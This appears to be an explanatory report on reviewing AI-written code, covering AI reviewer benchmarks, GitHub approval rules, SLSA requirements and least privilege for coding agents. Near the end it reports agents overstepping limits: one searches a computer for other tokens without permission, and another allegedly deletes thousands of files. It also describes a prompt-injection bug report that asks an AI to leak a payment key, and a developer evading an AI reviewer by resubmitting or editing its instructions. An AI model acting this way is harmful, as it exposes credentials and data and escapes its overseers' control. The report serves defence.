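*Code Reviewer Recommendation for High Risk Diffs at Scale* (Paraspatki, Reznicek and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial at Meta on more than 15,000 code changes that an AI model had scored among the 5% most likely to cause a production incident. In half of the experiment, Meta's system assigned an additional reviewer who knew the code. It also warned developers who tried to merge their changes without resolving the risk, but they could override the warning by giving a reason.

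Changes that received this treatment drew more comments and more revisions. The share whose final version scored below the high-risk threshold rose by 9.56%, while reviewing time rose by only 0.45%. This is good evidence that a company can direct attention to particular changes with little extra reviewing time. But the main outcome was the model's own risk score, not the number of faults that reached users. The trial also tested the extra reviewer and the warning together, and it didn't separate agents' changes from people's.

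Other proposals have less evidence behind them.

**Size limits.** The finding that people accept more wrong edits in complex code gives some indirect support for limiting the size of changes. *The effects of change decomposition on code review* (2018) reports a controlled experiment on splitting up large changes, run before coding agents existed. But small changes aren't always simple. If an agent meets a size limit by splitting one large change into eight that depend on each other, a reviewer may find the whole harder to understand.

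*Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (Crupi, Tufano and Bavota, 2026) cites an earlier study by Fregnan and colleagues, which found that the order in which reviewers read files affects how likely they are to find the bugs in them. A team could therefore show the refund calculation before the files that only change its appearance. This takes almost no effort, but it only redirects reviewers' attention, so it helps only if the team puts the right files first.

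A related idea is to hide an AI's comments until the human reviewer has submitted her own. Tufano and colleagues suggest this after seeing how strongly GPT-4's reviews steered people, but they didn't test it. Hiding the comments should keep her reading independent, but she would spend time on small errors that the AI would have caught.

Yu and colleagues propose rotating reviewers so that nobody handles too many of the agents' pull requests, and having someone recheck a sample after a long run of approvals. They tested neither proposal. Rotation can replace a reviewer who knows the payment code with one who doesn't, and Farrag cites research in which parts of a program tended to have more defects after release when their reviewers lacked expertise in them. Rechecking a sample avoids that problem, so it seems better to try that first.

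**Planted faults.** A team could occasionally slip a known fault into a change and see whether the reviewer catches it. Several of the experiments above planted faults for research, but none tested whether doing so regularly keeps reviewers alert. The team would need a reliable way to stop missed faults from being merged, and reviewers would have to agree to the scheme beforehand, or they might reasonably resent it. Even if planted faults didn't keep reviewers alert, they would let the team estimate its detection rate, which it can't do from approvals, comments or review times.

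## AI systems as code reviewers

An AI reviewer is an AI system that comments on proposed code changes, and some teams also let it approve them. Researchers can measure how many bugs an AI reviewer catches more easily than how many a person catches, because they can run the AI on hundreds of old changes whose bugs are now known.

### How an AI reviewer works

At the online shop, an AI reviewer would first read the diff, title and description that a colleague sees, then explore the code around the change. CodeRabbit, a widely installed AI reviewer, copies the whole repository and maps which parts of the code depend on which, as Lin, Liang and colleagues describe in *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?* (2026). It also runs more than 25 conventional checking programs, reads the project's past bug reports, keeps notes on developers' feedback and searches the web for documentation.

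Some AI reviewers can run the code as well as read it. GitHub's *Auto-resolution and analysis updates in Copilot code review* (2026) explains that Copilot can build the software, run its tests and execute short scripts to check a suspected problem. For the shop's refund button, it could call the refund function with £25 and look at the number the code sends to the payment company.

GitHub's *Copilot code review* (2026), a changelog entry from 6 November, describes a default "Balanced" setting in which three models review the change and another combines their findings. A 17 November entry with the same main title introduces an "Adaptive" setting that gives routine changes a quick pass and risky ones a deeper look.

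Kleene, an in-house AI reviewer at the company GA technologies, divides its work among sub-reviewers that use different sources of information. According to *From Code Review Comments to Reuse in Production* (2026), one type reads only the code, another consults outside sources, and a third reads the project's written rules. None has access to the conversation in which the code was written. A sub-reviewer may report a problem only if it decides that the problem could cause a fault or future trouble, that it affects others who write similar code, and that the evidence would persuade the developer.

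An AI code review usually consists of a short overview and comments on particular lines, often with suggested fixes. GitHub lets teams make Copilot's approvals binding.

### How many bugs AI reviewers find

The most informative recent test comes from *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026). In a "lights-off" factory, AI both writes and reviews the code with little or no human supervision. The researchers collected real bugs from the histories of 98 popular open-source projects and traced each one to the pull request that introduced it. In half of the 1,000 tasks, a human reviewer had caught the bug before the merge; in the other half, the bug was merged and fixed later.

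The AI reviewer receives the repository as it stood at the time, and nobody tells it that the change contains a bug. It lists its findings in order of severity. Three AI judges then decide by majority vote whether any of the first five findings describes the known bug.

| Model | Found, of bugs caught before merge | Found, of bugs discovered after merge | Average cost per review |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
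| Claude Opus 5 | 79.6% | 64.2% | $3.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 70.0% | 46.6% | $1.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 65.6% | 49.0% | $1.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 63.9% | 47.8% | $0.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 59.1% | 36.4% | $1.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 43.0% | 23.0% | $0.2 |

Claude Opus 5 found 71.9% of the bugs overall, compared with 47.7% for Claude Opus 4.6, which came out about five months earlier. The 64.2% figure is perhaps more impressive, because all of those bugs had already got past the projects' own safeguards.

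Opus 5 found more bugs than Opus 4.6 partly because it reported more findings, about six per change compared with about two. If only the first finding for each change counts, Opus 5 found about 42% of the bugs and Opus 4.6 about 36%. The longer list helps a developer who reads all of it, but it also gives her more to check.

Yang and colleagues didn't measure false alarms. Each task has only one known bug, so nobody knows how many of the other findings were real problems. The sample also leaves out undiscovered bugs. Most of the researchers work at Microsoft, which owns GitHub and sells Copilot, although the benchmark mainly compares other companies' models.

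The same reviewers' detection fell by up to 25.5% on 800 further tasks from two very large company repositories. In the open-source tasks, 46.1% of the bugs were visible in the diff itself, compared with 22.8% in the company tasks. Yang and colleagues calculate that this difference explains a fifth of the drop. Some of the rest could be because the models saw the open-source projects, and possibly even the fixes, during training. A company with private code should therefore expect results closer to those on the company tasks.

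Older benchmarks gave lower results. *Code Review Agent Benchmark* (March 2026) found that review agents identified about 40% of the issues human reviewers had raised. In *CR-Bench-v2* (November 2026), Pereira, Sinha and colleagues reported that the best systems found about a third of known defects in 174 Python pull requests, but their strongest reviewing model was the older GPT-5.2. AI judges rated 78.0% of the comments from another system they tested, Google's Gemini Code Assist, as useful, yet it found only 8.1% of the known defects. A team that judges a reviewer by whether its comments seem sensible could easily overlook that it misses most defects.

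### False alarms and wrong approvals

Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, measured both kinds of error using Claude's 5.5 models. Two of the three authors work for a company that makes an agent tool with this kind of review built in. The study used 90 agent-written patches for Django, a framework for building websites, all of which had passed a benchmark's tests. Stronger tests and a recheck of the labels showed that 55 were wrong and 35 were correct. Each of three models reviewed every patch at three levels of effort and could write and run its own tests.

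The reviewers rejected correct patches in only 27 of 315 reviews (8.6%), but they accepted wrong patches in 290 of 495 (59%). Even at the strictest setting, Opus 5.5 at high effort, the reviewer accepted 45% of the wrong patches.

These patches were harder to judge than ordinary ones because each wrong patch had already passed one set of tests. For 32 of the 55, it's also debatable whether the original request required the behaviour that the stronger tests checked. So 45% is probably too high an estimate for everyday work. Still, the reviewer's approval is weak evidence when the code already looks right and passes its tests, which is when a team would most like a second opinion.

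Developers using earlier AI reviewers got many more unwanted comments. Lin and colleagues studied 31,073 CodeRabbit comments that received replies in public projects between September 2023 and September 2025. Developers accepted 36.4% of them, discussed 7.3% and rejected 56.3%. Some of the rejected comments were correct but out of scope or contrary to the project's habits, so the rejection rate isn't a false-alarm rate. Developers didn't reply to about nine in ten of CodeRabbit's comments in these projects, but they may have made fixes in response to some of them.

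More comments from reviewer bots don't necessarily help. *On the Footprints of Reviewer Bots' Feedback on Agentic Pull Requests* (2026) found that as bots left more comments on a pull request, the average relevance of those comments fell. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) reports that elaborate prompts asking for more careful reasoning can make a model more likely to criticise correct code.

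### When AI reviewers fail

Yang and colleagues also examined which bugs the reviewers missed. The odds of detection were 2.6 times as high for a bug visible in the diff as for one that required knowledge of other files, the project or how the program behaves when it runs. The odds were lower for large changes and for changes that mixed several kinds of file. They were about half as high when the pull request was a bug fix, perhaps because the reviewer focused more on whether the fix worked than on what else it might break.

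Across the six strongest models, the AI reviewer opened the file containing the bug in 95.6% of runs and reported something about that file in 80.2%, but identified the bug in only 56.2%. Reviewers spent about three quarters of their steps reading and searching and only 8% running code. The text that accompanies a change can also mislead AI reviewers.

In Newman and colleagues' survey of one company, 54% of respondents said that AI comments were incomplete at least half the time, and many complained that the comments ignored unwritten project knowledge. For instance, everyone on a shop's payments team may know that refunds over £500 need a manager's approval. If nobody has written this down, the AI reviewer cannot detect that a change skips the step.

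Teams can pay for more thorough reviews. With GPT-5.6 Luna, raising the effort setting from its lowest to its highest level increased the detection rate from about 36% to 57%, at 23 times the cost. Asking GPT-5.6 Sol for a fuller list of findings raised its detection rate by 5.3 percentage points at about the same cost. The same instruction barely helped Opus 5, which already produced long lists.

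### Two reviewers who miss the same bugs

Suppose two reviewers each miss 30% of defects. If their misses are independent, both miss 0.3 × 0.3, or 9%. If their misses are correlated, the share that both miss is:

joint miss = m₁·m₂ + r·√(m₁(1−m₁)·m₂(1−m₂))

Here m₁ and m₂ are the two miss rates and r is the correlation between the misses. The correlation is 0 if the misses are independent. When the miss rates are equal, it is 1 if both reviewers miss exactly the same defects. With a correlation of 0.5, the second term adds 0.5 × 0.21, or 10.5 percentage points, so 19.5% of defects get past both reviewers. The second reviewer then catches only 35% of the defects that the first misses, instead of 70%.

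The formula also applies to an author and a reviewer, since an author "misses" a defect by writing it without noticing. If one model does both jobs, its training is the same for both. The model that wrote the code behind the 25p refund may repeat the assumption, when it reviews that code, that the payment company's server expects pounds. It may also interpret an ambiguous request the same way both times.

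Researchers have measured shared errors mostly in code that models write, using an old idea called N-version programming. Several teams write the same program separately, and the finished programs vote on each answer. The vote helps most if the programs fail on different inputs. Monperrus, who wants several AI reviewers to agree before a merge, tested this with Ron and Baudry in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026). They had agents from several companies write 48 versions of one program and ran them on a million inputs. Two or more versions failed on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the versions failed independently. Many of the shared failures came from difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification, which a different model won't necessarily read any better.

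Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) found a similar partial benefit across twelve models and 224 problems. Voting achieved about 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, and less than 30% when a single model had written all the versions.

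Better models may not solve this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that, on tasks other than coding, more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors. Models make fewer mistakes as they improve, but they may share a larger proportion of those that remain.

### Does a different model help?

Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, measured how often two AI reviewers miss the same errors. The test used 30 pieces of work by Claude Opus 4.6, containing 150 planted errors. A fresh session of the same model found 56 of them and GPT-5.4 found 64. The two reviewers had 35 finds and 65 misses in common, which gives a correlation of about 0.31 in the formula above.

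Together the two models found 85 errors, while two reviews by Claude found 64. Two reviews by GPT-5.4 did almost as well as the mixed pair, so the gain may have come from GPT-5.4 being the better reviewer rather than from using a different model. Only a third of the work was code. A program matched the findings to the planted errors, and nobody checked the matches by hand.

*Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that skill matters a great deal. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 each attempted 116 programming-contest problems. Without running the code, each model then reviewed both sets of answers and rewrote any it judged wrong. The table shows the share of final answers that passed hidden tests.

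| Author | No review | Claude Opus 4.7 reviews | GPT-5.5 reviews |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 84.5% |

GPT-5.5 got 33 problems wrong. It fixed 21 of them when it reviewed its own work, and Claude fixed 26. A model can evidently find many of its own mistakes on a second reading. But when GPT-5.5 reviewed Claude's answers, it fixed 3 and broke 13. A weaker reviewer can therefore do harm even when it is a different model from the one it reviews, at least if nobody checks its corrections.

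Yang and colleagues also compared mixed and same-model teams. Combining three reviews by GPT-5.6 Sol raised its average detection rate from 57.3% to 60.8%. Combining reviews from three different models raised it to 59.8%. Both arrangements cost about three and a half times as much as a single review. This is some evidence that mixing models adds little on its own, though the agent that combined the reviews may have discarded good findings.

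GitHub reports a larger benefit from using several agents in its cheapest reviews, where developers addressed 47% more high-severity comments per review. That figure measures how developers responded to the comments, not how many of the bugs the agents caught.

*Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) found that models tend to rate a patch as more correct in the conversation where they wrote it than in a fresh one. A team can easily avoid this by starting each review in a new session, as Kleene does. This removes the reminder of who wrote the code, but any mistaken beliefs the model acquired in training remain.

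Pairing a model with a human reviewer may give more independent reviews than pairing it with a second model. In Yang and colleagues' open-source tasks, people missed half of the bugs before the merge, Opus 5 missed 28.1%, and both missed 17.9%. These rates give a correlation of about 0.17 between the human and model misses. The estimate is rough because the researchers set the even split between bugs that people caught and bugs that they missed, and including bugs that nobody has found would probably raise it.

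### How often agents review agents' code

Many companies already have agents check agents' work. LeadDev, a publisher for engineering managers, surveyed 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe, 325 of whom finished the questionnaire. Kerner reports that 47% said their organisations rely on coding agents to review code the same agents wrote. CodeRabbit, which sponsored the survey, sells a separate code-review tool, so it has a commercial interest in making self-review look common and risky.

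In the survey that produced the 47% figure, 82% said developers still manually review most or all AI-generated code before merging it, so the figure doesn't mean that nearly half of companies have stopped reading code. And 74% said a person always or usually verifies what the AI review tool flags, though this can't reveal a bug the tool missed.

*AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (Selvanayagam and Ghaleb, 2026) identified 248,641 agent pull requests on public GitHub that at least one AI product had reviewed by April 2026. These made up 8.8% of the agent pull requests the researchers could identify. In 208,145 of the reviewed pull requests, the same product had written and reviewed the change, and Copilot accounted for most of these. One product may run several models, so the same model didn't necessarily do both.

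### What AI review can replace

The case for AI review is strong when a team mainly needs to find more bugs. In Selvanayagam and Ghaleb's data, the first AI review typically arrived within five minutes. A review costs a few dollars at most, and fatigue doesn't affect an AI reviewer, however many pull requests it handles. In Yang and colleagues' comparison, AI reviewers were relatively better than people at catching severe bugs and reliability problems.

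Yang and colleagues estimate that people and Opus 5 together would catch 82.1% of the bugs. They added the bugs that people caught before the merge to those that Opus 5 found among the rest, which assumes that people would catch just as many if they could see an AI's comments. The experiment with 29 developers gives some reason to doubt that assumption, because those who started from an AI's review concentrated on the places it mentioned.

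People were relatively better at noticing code that would be hard to maintain. They also learn from reviewing, and a team loses that benefit if it leaves the reviewing to AI. Human reviewers can also question a human author about their intent, but *Trust-Calibrated Code Review* (2026) points out that they can't question an AI author in the same way, because the model may invent its account of its reasoning.

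An AI reviewer can't take responsibility for the changes it approves. LeadDev asked who is accountable when one agent writes a change, another reviews it and an automated system merges it. The most common answer, from 48% of respondents, was the person who requested the change, while 14% chose the person who approved it. The requester may have seen only a one-line task and a message that the review passed, so a team that adopts this arrangement needs to tell requesters beforehand that they are accountable for the change and give them time to read it.

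## Protected branches and required approvals

Teams on GitHub can protect a branch with a ruleset, a list of conditions that a change must meet before anyone can merge it. The conditions cover which accounts approved the change and which checks passed, but not whether anybody read the change.

### How GitHub decides whether to allow a merge

Suppose a developer at the online shop wants to merge a change to the refund button. According to GitHub's *Available rules for rulesets*, whether the merge is allowed can depend on six conditions, most of which the shop has to turn on itself.

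1. How the change arrived. The team can insist that every change comes through a pull request, though this setting alone doesn't require anybody to approve it.
2. Who approved it. GitHub counts approvals from accounts with permission to write to the repository. If a reviewer has requested changes instead, the merge stays blocked until that reviewer approves or someone with write permission dismisses the objection.
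3. Whether the approvals still apply. GitHub records the diff as it stood when each reviewer approved, and can cancel the approval if the diff later changes. A milder setting keeps old approvals but requires one from somebody other than the last person to push code to the branch.
4. Which files it touches. If the payment form has several code owners, approval from any one of them is enough. GitHub's *Required reviewer rule is now generally available* (2026) describes a stricter option, under which changes to login files, for example, need two approvals from the security team.
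5. Which checks passed. In the strict version of this rule, the branch must also include the latest code from the main line.
6. Who is exempt. People, teams and apps on a bypass list can skip the rules.

Agents make two of these settings riskier. An agent working through a developer's account has the developer's write permission, so it could dismiss a reviewer's objection unless the team has restricted who may do that. Apps can also be on the bypass list, so a team that wants fewer interruptions could add its coding agent, exempting it from every other rule in the set.

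An approval given two seconds after a pull request is opened counts as much as one given after an afternoon of reading. This was also true when people wrote all the code, but an approval then at least meant that a second person had looked at the change or claimed to have.

### One person with two accounts

GitHub doesn't let authors approve their own pull requests. But if an agent opens a pull request from its own account, GitHub records the agent as the author, so this rule alone doesn't stop the developer who instructed the agent from approving the pull request.

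GitHub has closed this gap for its own agent. GitHub's *Review output from Copilot* explains that if a repository requires approvals, the approval of the person who asked for the change doesn't count, and another reviewer must approve. Under GitHub's description, the requester can still click "approve", but Microsoft's *Security, risks, and limitations of the Copilot Cloud Agent* states that they can't.

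The rule has no effect in a repository that requires no approvals. It covers the person who asked Copilot to create the pull request, but GitHub doesn't mention colleagues who join later. If a colleague comments on the pull request to tell Copilot to rewrite half of it, then approves the result, that approval counts on a literal reading of the rule, even though the colleague is partly reviewing their own instructions. Requiring approval from someone other than the last person to push wouldn't help, because Copilot pushed the changes. A team that uses another company's agent can't assume that GitHub applies the same rule to that agent.

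### Agents that use a person's account

GitHub can exclude the requester only if it can detect that an agent did the work. It can do this for Copilot's cloud agent because, according to GitHub's *Application card*, each commit lists Copilot as the author and the person who started the task as co-author. Each commit is also signed and links to the agent's session log.

Many other agents act through a person's identity. When an app makes a request on a user's behalf, GitHub attributes the request to that user. The website adds the app's badge to the user's picture, and the audit log lists the user as the actor but records that the request came through an app. Agents also commonly use a personal access token, a kind of password for programs. Microsoft's *Identify supported Access Tokens* explains that such a token belongs to a specific user and gives the same access to repositories as that user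 has.

If the shop's developer uses an agent this way to write code, it weakens the two-person rule only modestly. GitHub treats her as the author, so a colleague still has to approve the code, though he may wrongly assume that she wrote it and understands it.

Approvals by agents are more worrying. An agent with a developer's token can do whatever that developer can do, within the limits set for the token, and that may include approving pull requests. If the colleague has told his own agent to "clear my review queue", it could approve the refund change in his name. The record would then show two people, although one agent wrote the code, another approved it, and neither person may have read it.

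The badge and the audit log help somebody investigate afterwards, but none of the merge rules GitHub lists depends on the kind of token used to give an approval. Requiring signed commits doesn't solve this either, because an agent that can use a developer's signing key can create commits with her valid signature.

Giving every agent its own account makes it clearer who did the work, but it may also let the developer who requested the work approve it, which she couldn't do if the agent had submitted it under her name. Teams can prevent this by barring requesters from approving the work, as GitHub does for Copilot.

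### When an AI's approval counts

Until 1 September 2026, Copilot could comment on a pull request but couldn't help it meet the required number of approvals. GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) announced that administrators can let Copilot submit approvals that count towards that number. Every Copilot review now also includes an assessment of whether the pull request is ready to approve, but this assessment doesn't affect merging.

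Real approvals from Copilot are off by default, and GitHub released the feature as a public preview. Enterprise administrators can forbid them or leave the choice to each organisation in the enterprise. An organisation can turn them on or off for all its repositories, choose particular repositories, or let each repository's administrators decide. Those administrators can also choose which file paths Copilot may approve, so the shop could allow it to approve help pages but not the payment form. If someone pushes new commits, GitHub withdraws Copilot's approval and the author has to request another review.

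These limits are sensible, but GitHub's own advice in the application card is to use Copilot's reviews to supplement human reviews, not to replace them. In a repository that requires one approval, however, turning the feature on lets Copilot's review replace the human one.

Five days before the September announcement, GitHub extended automatic Copilot reviews to pull requests written by bots, including Copilot's own cloud agent. The announcement lists no exception for changes that Copilot wrote. If there is none, Copilot can supply the one required approval for its own change, even though the developer who asked for the change can't. A team should test this before letting Copilot's approvals count.

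Anthropic introduced a similar product on 23 November, according to *Claude Ship* (Cornelißen, 2026). The public beta's documentation, *Claude Approvals*, describes a policy file in which a team sets how many people must approve changes to each part of the code and where Claude may approve them. Claude reads the policy from the main branch, so a pull request can't loosen the rules that govern it. But anyone who can merge a policy file into the main branch can turn the system on.

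Anthropic warns in its documentation that a pull request can merge when only its author has looked at it, and lists several ways this can happen. The author can count toward the number of people a policy requires, so a policy that requires one person may be met without anyone else. If a policy requires no people, a bot's pull request can merge without any person having looked at it. Claude's approval can also satisfy GitHub's own approval rule. Letting Claude approve pull requests doesn't automatically start a code review, so Claude can approve a change that no person or tool has reviewed.

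### What the two-person rule still guarantees

The table shows the minimum number of people who must take part in a merge when a repository requires one approval. It assumes that no one has bypass rights and that no agent approves through a person's account.

| Who submits the change | Whose approval counts | Fewest people involved |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A developer | Another person's | 2 |
| Copilot, at a developer's request | Any person's except the requester's | 2 |
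| An agent with its own account and no special rule | Any person's, including the requester's | 1 |
| A developer | An AI reviewer's | 1 |
| An agent, at a developer's request | An AI reviewer's | 1, who may not have read the code |
| An agent that starts on a schedule | An AI reviewer's | 0, if merging is automatic too |

How much a team loses in the lower rows depends on why it adopted the rule. An AI reviewer can catch honest mistakes, but it doesn't give the team a second person who knows the payment code.

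The rule is also meant to stop one dishonest employee from putting harmful code into the product. A dishonest developer who needs a colleague's approval usually gets one try, because a second suspicious change would draw attention, but with an AI reviewer she can keep trying. Suppose the AI would approve a disguised version of her change 20% of the time. If she can submit five versions and each has an independent chance, the probability that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. The real figure would be lower if the reviewer tends to spot the same trick each time. GitHub also encourages developers to run Copilot's review privately in their code editor before submitting, which helps honest developers but may let a dishonest one test disguised versions without colleagues seeing the failed attempts.

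A developer might be able to change an AI reviewer's instructions. Teams often keep these instructions in files in the same repository as the code. GitHub warns that unauthorised edits to such files can change how agents behave, and recommends rules that require a person to review the edits. Without such a rule, one developer could weaken the instructions and then submit harmful code.

When a team gives one AI the right to approve changes, raising the number of required approvals from one to two would keep a second person involved. But if the team has authorised two AIs, such as Copilot and Claude, they could supply both approvals.

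A more reliable fix is to require approval from a team that contains only people. Charlie Labs' *Repo safety*, documentation from a company that sells a coding agent, recommends this for any branch that needs protection. It works only in repositories that belong to an organisation, because GitHub doesn't offer team rules for personal ones. It guarantees that a person approves the change, but that person may be the developer who instructed the agent. To guarantee that a second person is involved, the shop could require two approvals from the team, though this would mean more reviewing. It would still have to forbid agents from approving through members' accounts.

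Since November, GitHub has marked Copilot's reviews in the data that other programs can read. A team could therefore count how many of the past month's merges had only an AI's approval and check which ones it later reverted.

### What an outside standard requires

In *Copilot darf jetzt Pull Requests freigeben*, Cornelißen (2026) calls Copilot's approvals better designed than the headline suggests, but advises development teams to talk to someone outside the team before turning them on. One reason is that the company may have promised customers or auditors that two people approve every change.

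Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA) is a security standard for software producers. SLSA's *Source* sets four levels for how an organisation manages its code. The fourth and highest requires two "trusted persons" to agree to every change to a protected branch, and defines a trusted person as a human whom the organisation has authorised to propose and approve changes. The standard doesn't mention AI reviewers explicitly, but its definition means they can't be one of the two. An organisation therefore doesn't meet the fourth level if it lets Copilot give the only approval on a developer's change.

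The standard is harder to apply when an agent submits the change. It requires either a trusted person who uploads the change and a different one who reviews it, or two trusted reviewers. An agent isn't a trusted person, so if it counts as the uploader, two people have to review. If the developer behind the agent counts as the uploader, one other reviewer is enough. GitHub's rule for Copilot guarantees only one reviewer besides the developer who requested the change, so it meets the standard if that developer counts as the uploader but may not if the agent does.

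SLSA also lets an organisation give a "trusted robot" a permanent exception to a policy. Its examples are Dependabot, which updates outside packages, and a bot that moves code between repositories. The exception can let a robot merge certain changes without two-person review, but it doesn't let the robot act as a reviewer. The standard requires that no one person can influence the robot's identity or code. A general coding agent fits this category poorly, because its purpose is to write whatever one developer asks for.

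Even SLSA's fourth level can't establish that the two people paid attention. It requires the platform to show reviewers the change clearly and reviewers to approve the final version, but it only recommends that reviews cover security. An optional addition, called expert code review, requires approval from experts in every part of the code that a change touches, though one person who is an expert in several parts can approve for all of them.

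### Who answers for an agent's code

An author's sense of responsibility for a change is a safeguard too, although no platform setting can enforce it.

Under GitHub's guidance for large companies, the person who started the agent is its first reviewer and a co-author, and the approver shares responsibility for the merged result. Anthropic's Claude Code team has the motto "You land it, you own it", where landing a change means merging it. Wang (2026) explains in *How the Claude Code team does code review* that the team tries to minimize human review time without increasing reverts or incidents.

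A team that reviews less relies more on the owner having understood the code. If Copilot gives the approval, no human approver shares the responsibility.

*Who Pays the Review Cost?* examines how reviewers decide whether someone takes responsibility for an agent's change. It draws on a survey of 239 practitioners from 31 countries, 78% of whom had reviewed at least ten AI-written pull requests. One question was how likely they were to accept a change without asking for further explanation if it had passed its automated checks.

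| Type of change | Likely to accept from a person | Likely to accept from an AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Minor cleanup | 86.2% | 73.6% |
| Documentation | 85.4% | 66.9% |
| New tests for existing behaviour | 79.5% | 61.5% |
| Restructuring that should not change behaviour | 52.3% | 19.7% |
| Performance improvement | 23.0% | 12.1% |
| Login or other security code | 8.4% | 5.4% |

The gap is largest for restructuring, where the author claims that the code's behavior is unchanged and tests may not reveal a mistake. Reviewers apparently trust this claim more readily from a colleague than from an agent. For security code, they wanted an explanation from nearly everyone. The figures probably overstate the effect of AI authorship, because the question about AI always came second and asked specifically about additional *human* explanation.

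Reviewers also look for an owner before they start. In the survey, 41.8% wanted evidence that a known person would maintain the code, and 32.2% looked for an explicit statement of ownership. Only 19.2% applied the same entry criteria regardless of who wrote the change. When a change comes with neither explanation nor testing, the reviewer has to reconstruct its intent and check it, which the researchers call "reviewability debt". Of the 128 written answers about unequal effort that the researchers could classify, 43% described strain or frustration at having this work passed on to reviewers.

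When judging newcomers, reviewers gave more weight to behaviour during the review than to reputation. A professional response to first comments was highly influential for 82.4% of reviewers, compared with 23.4% for an active GitHub profile. However, an AI agent can also draft such a response.

### Rules in open-source projects

This problem is hardest for open-source maintainers, because a contributor may be a stranger who never returns. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* cites a survey by Hora and Robbes, who found AI policies in 118 of the 1,000 most-starred GitHub repositories. Of those policies, 78% permitted AI-assisted contributions, 51% required disclosure of AI use and 74% required human involvement. A minority of projects restrict or reject AI-written code because they worry about its origin, its quality or who will be accountable for it.

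Bans and disclosure rules depend largely on contributors' honesty, since an agent working through a contributor's account may leave no trace. But a maintainer who suspects that a contributor hasn't read their own submission can still point to the rule instead of arguing about the code. Chen and colleagues, cited in the same paper, found more disclosure and fuller review discussions in projects that had adopted an explicit AI policy. The policy may not be the cause, since projects that adopt one may differ from others in other ways.

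The survey paper argues that disclosure alone is too weak and that contributors should also show what the agent generated, what a person revised, which tests someone ran and who will maintain the result. Of the 171 usable answers to a question about which rule respondents would change, a third proposed requiring evidence suited to the type of change, such as a rollback plan for a database migration. Another 17.5% proposed limits on volume, such as a cap on each contributor's open AI-written pull requests. A further 15.2% proposed sending risky changes to the people responsible for that area of the code, which GitHub's rules for code owners and teams can already enforce.

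AutoGPT, an open-source project for building AI agents, has tried a stricter entry rule. GitHub's *Your contributors are AI-first now. Is your project?* reports that the project told agents it would automatically close any pull request that didn't follow its template, which includes a test plan. The maintainers built the tool to do this but didn't need to run it, because the agents complied. Human contributors strayed from the template more often, and the project is more lenient with them when they do. The rule gives reviewers better-organised submissions, but a completed template is now, if anything, a sign that an agent filled it in, so a maintainer who wants to know whether a person understands the change still has to ask.

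## Least privilege for coding agents

A protected branch controls what enters the shared code, but an agent can do harm without merging anything. To fix the shop's refund button, it reads files, installs packages and runs commands, and one wrong command could delete the customer database before the agent opens a pull request. The main safeguard at that stage is least privilege, which limits the agent to the access its task needs.

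### How programs get access

The shop's developer has accounts with the database host, the payment company and GitHub. To let a program act for her, she usually gives it a token or a similar credential called an API key, which the program sends with each request. A token can have an expiry date and a scope, which limits what the program may do with it, for example to reading a single repository.

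Many keys in everyday use grant broad access and last for years. NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post about agents and identity, explains that such a key doesn't prove who is using it. Anyone who copies it from a settings file or a log can do whatever the key allows.

The shop's automated release workflow also needs a key to put new code on the production servers, so GitHub stores the key as a secret and supplies it when the workflow runs. Anyone who can make that workflow run commands of their choice may be able to read the key.

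### Why agents strain the system

The quickest way to start a coding agent is to run it on the developer's computer, under her account. The agent can then open everything she can, including a system she needed once for a project three years ago. She may have forgotten she has that access, but the agent can find it while looking for a way to finish its task.

A team could give the agent less access, but it is hard to predict what a coding task will need. The refund fix might involve one file, or it might involve server logs, a new package and a test database. The agent gets stuck if the team grants too little, but granting everything it could conceivably need would leave its access barely restricted.

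An agent that gets stuck may also look for other credentials. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an agent whose login failed partway through a task. It began searching the computer's settings for other tokens without asking for permission. NIST warns that even an agent with strict limits may find abandoned credentials and use them to gain more access.

People also have little time to intervene. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* describes a case in which Claude Code allegedly deleted a developer's files at an average of about 470 a second. At that rate, a developer who stopped the agent after ten seconds would already have lost more than 4,000 files.

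### Prompt injection

Agents also read text that outsiders wrote, such as bug reports, web pages and third-party package documentation. A prompt injection is an instruction planted in such text to make the agent do an attacker's task instead of the user's.

A language model receives the developer's request and the text it is reading as one sequence of words. Training teaches the model to follow the developer and treat the rest as information, but no mechanism enforces this learned habit the way a database enforces a password. Suppose a bug report sent to an online shop contains a line asking any AI that reads it to include the shop's payment key in its reply. A human developer would find this suspicious, and an agent usually would too. But if the agent complies, it reveals the key through an account that was entitled to read it, so the attacker doesn't need to log in.

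Under least privilege, how much access an employee should have depends mainly on how careful and honest the employee is. An agent's access should also depend on whose text it will read, because any of those people might get the agent to use its permissions on their behalf.

The chance that a prompt injection succeeds varies a lot between models. Trajectory Labs, a testing company, tried 72 injections ten times each on model versions available in July 2026, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives the results.

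| Model and permission mode | Attacks that succeeded |
| --- | --- |
| Latest Claude models, no permission checks | 0.09% |
| Latest Claude models, automatic checks | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, no permission checks | 19.03% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, automatic checks | 5.83% |

Anthropic commissioned the test, and OpenAI had just released a new version of its automatic checks that might have done better. Claude's resistance came almost entirely from the model, which left hardly anything for the checks to stop.

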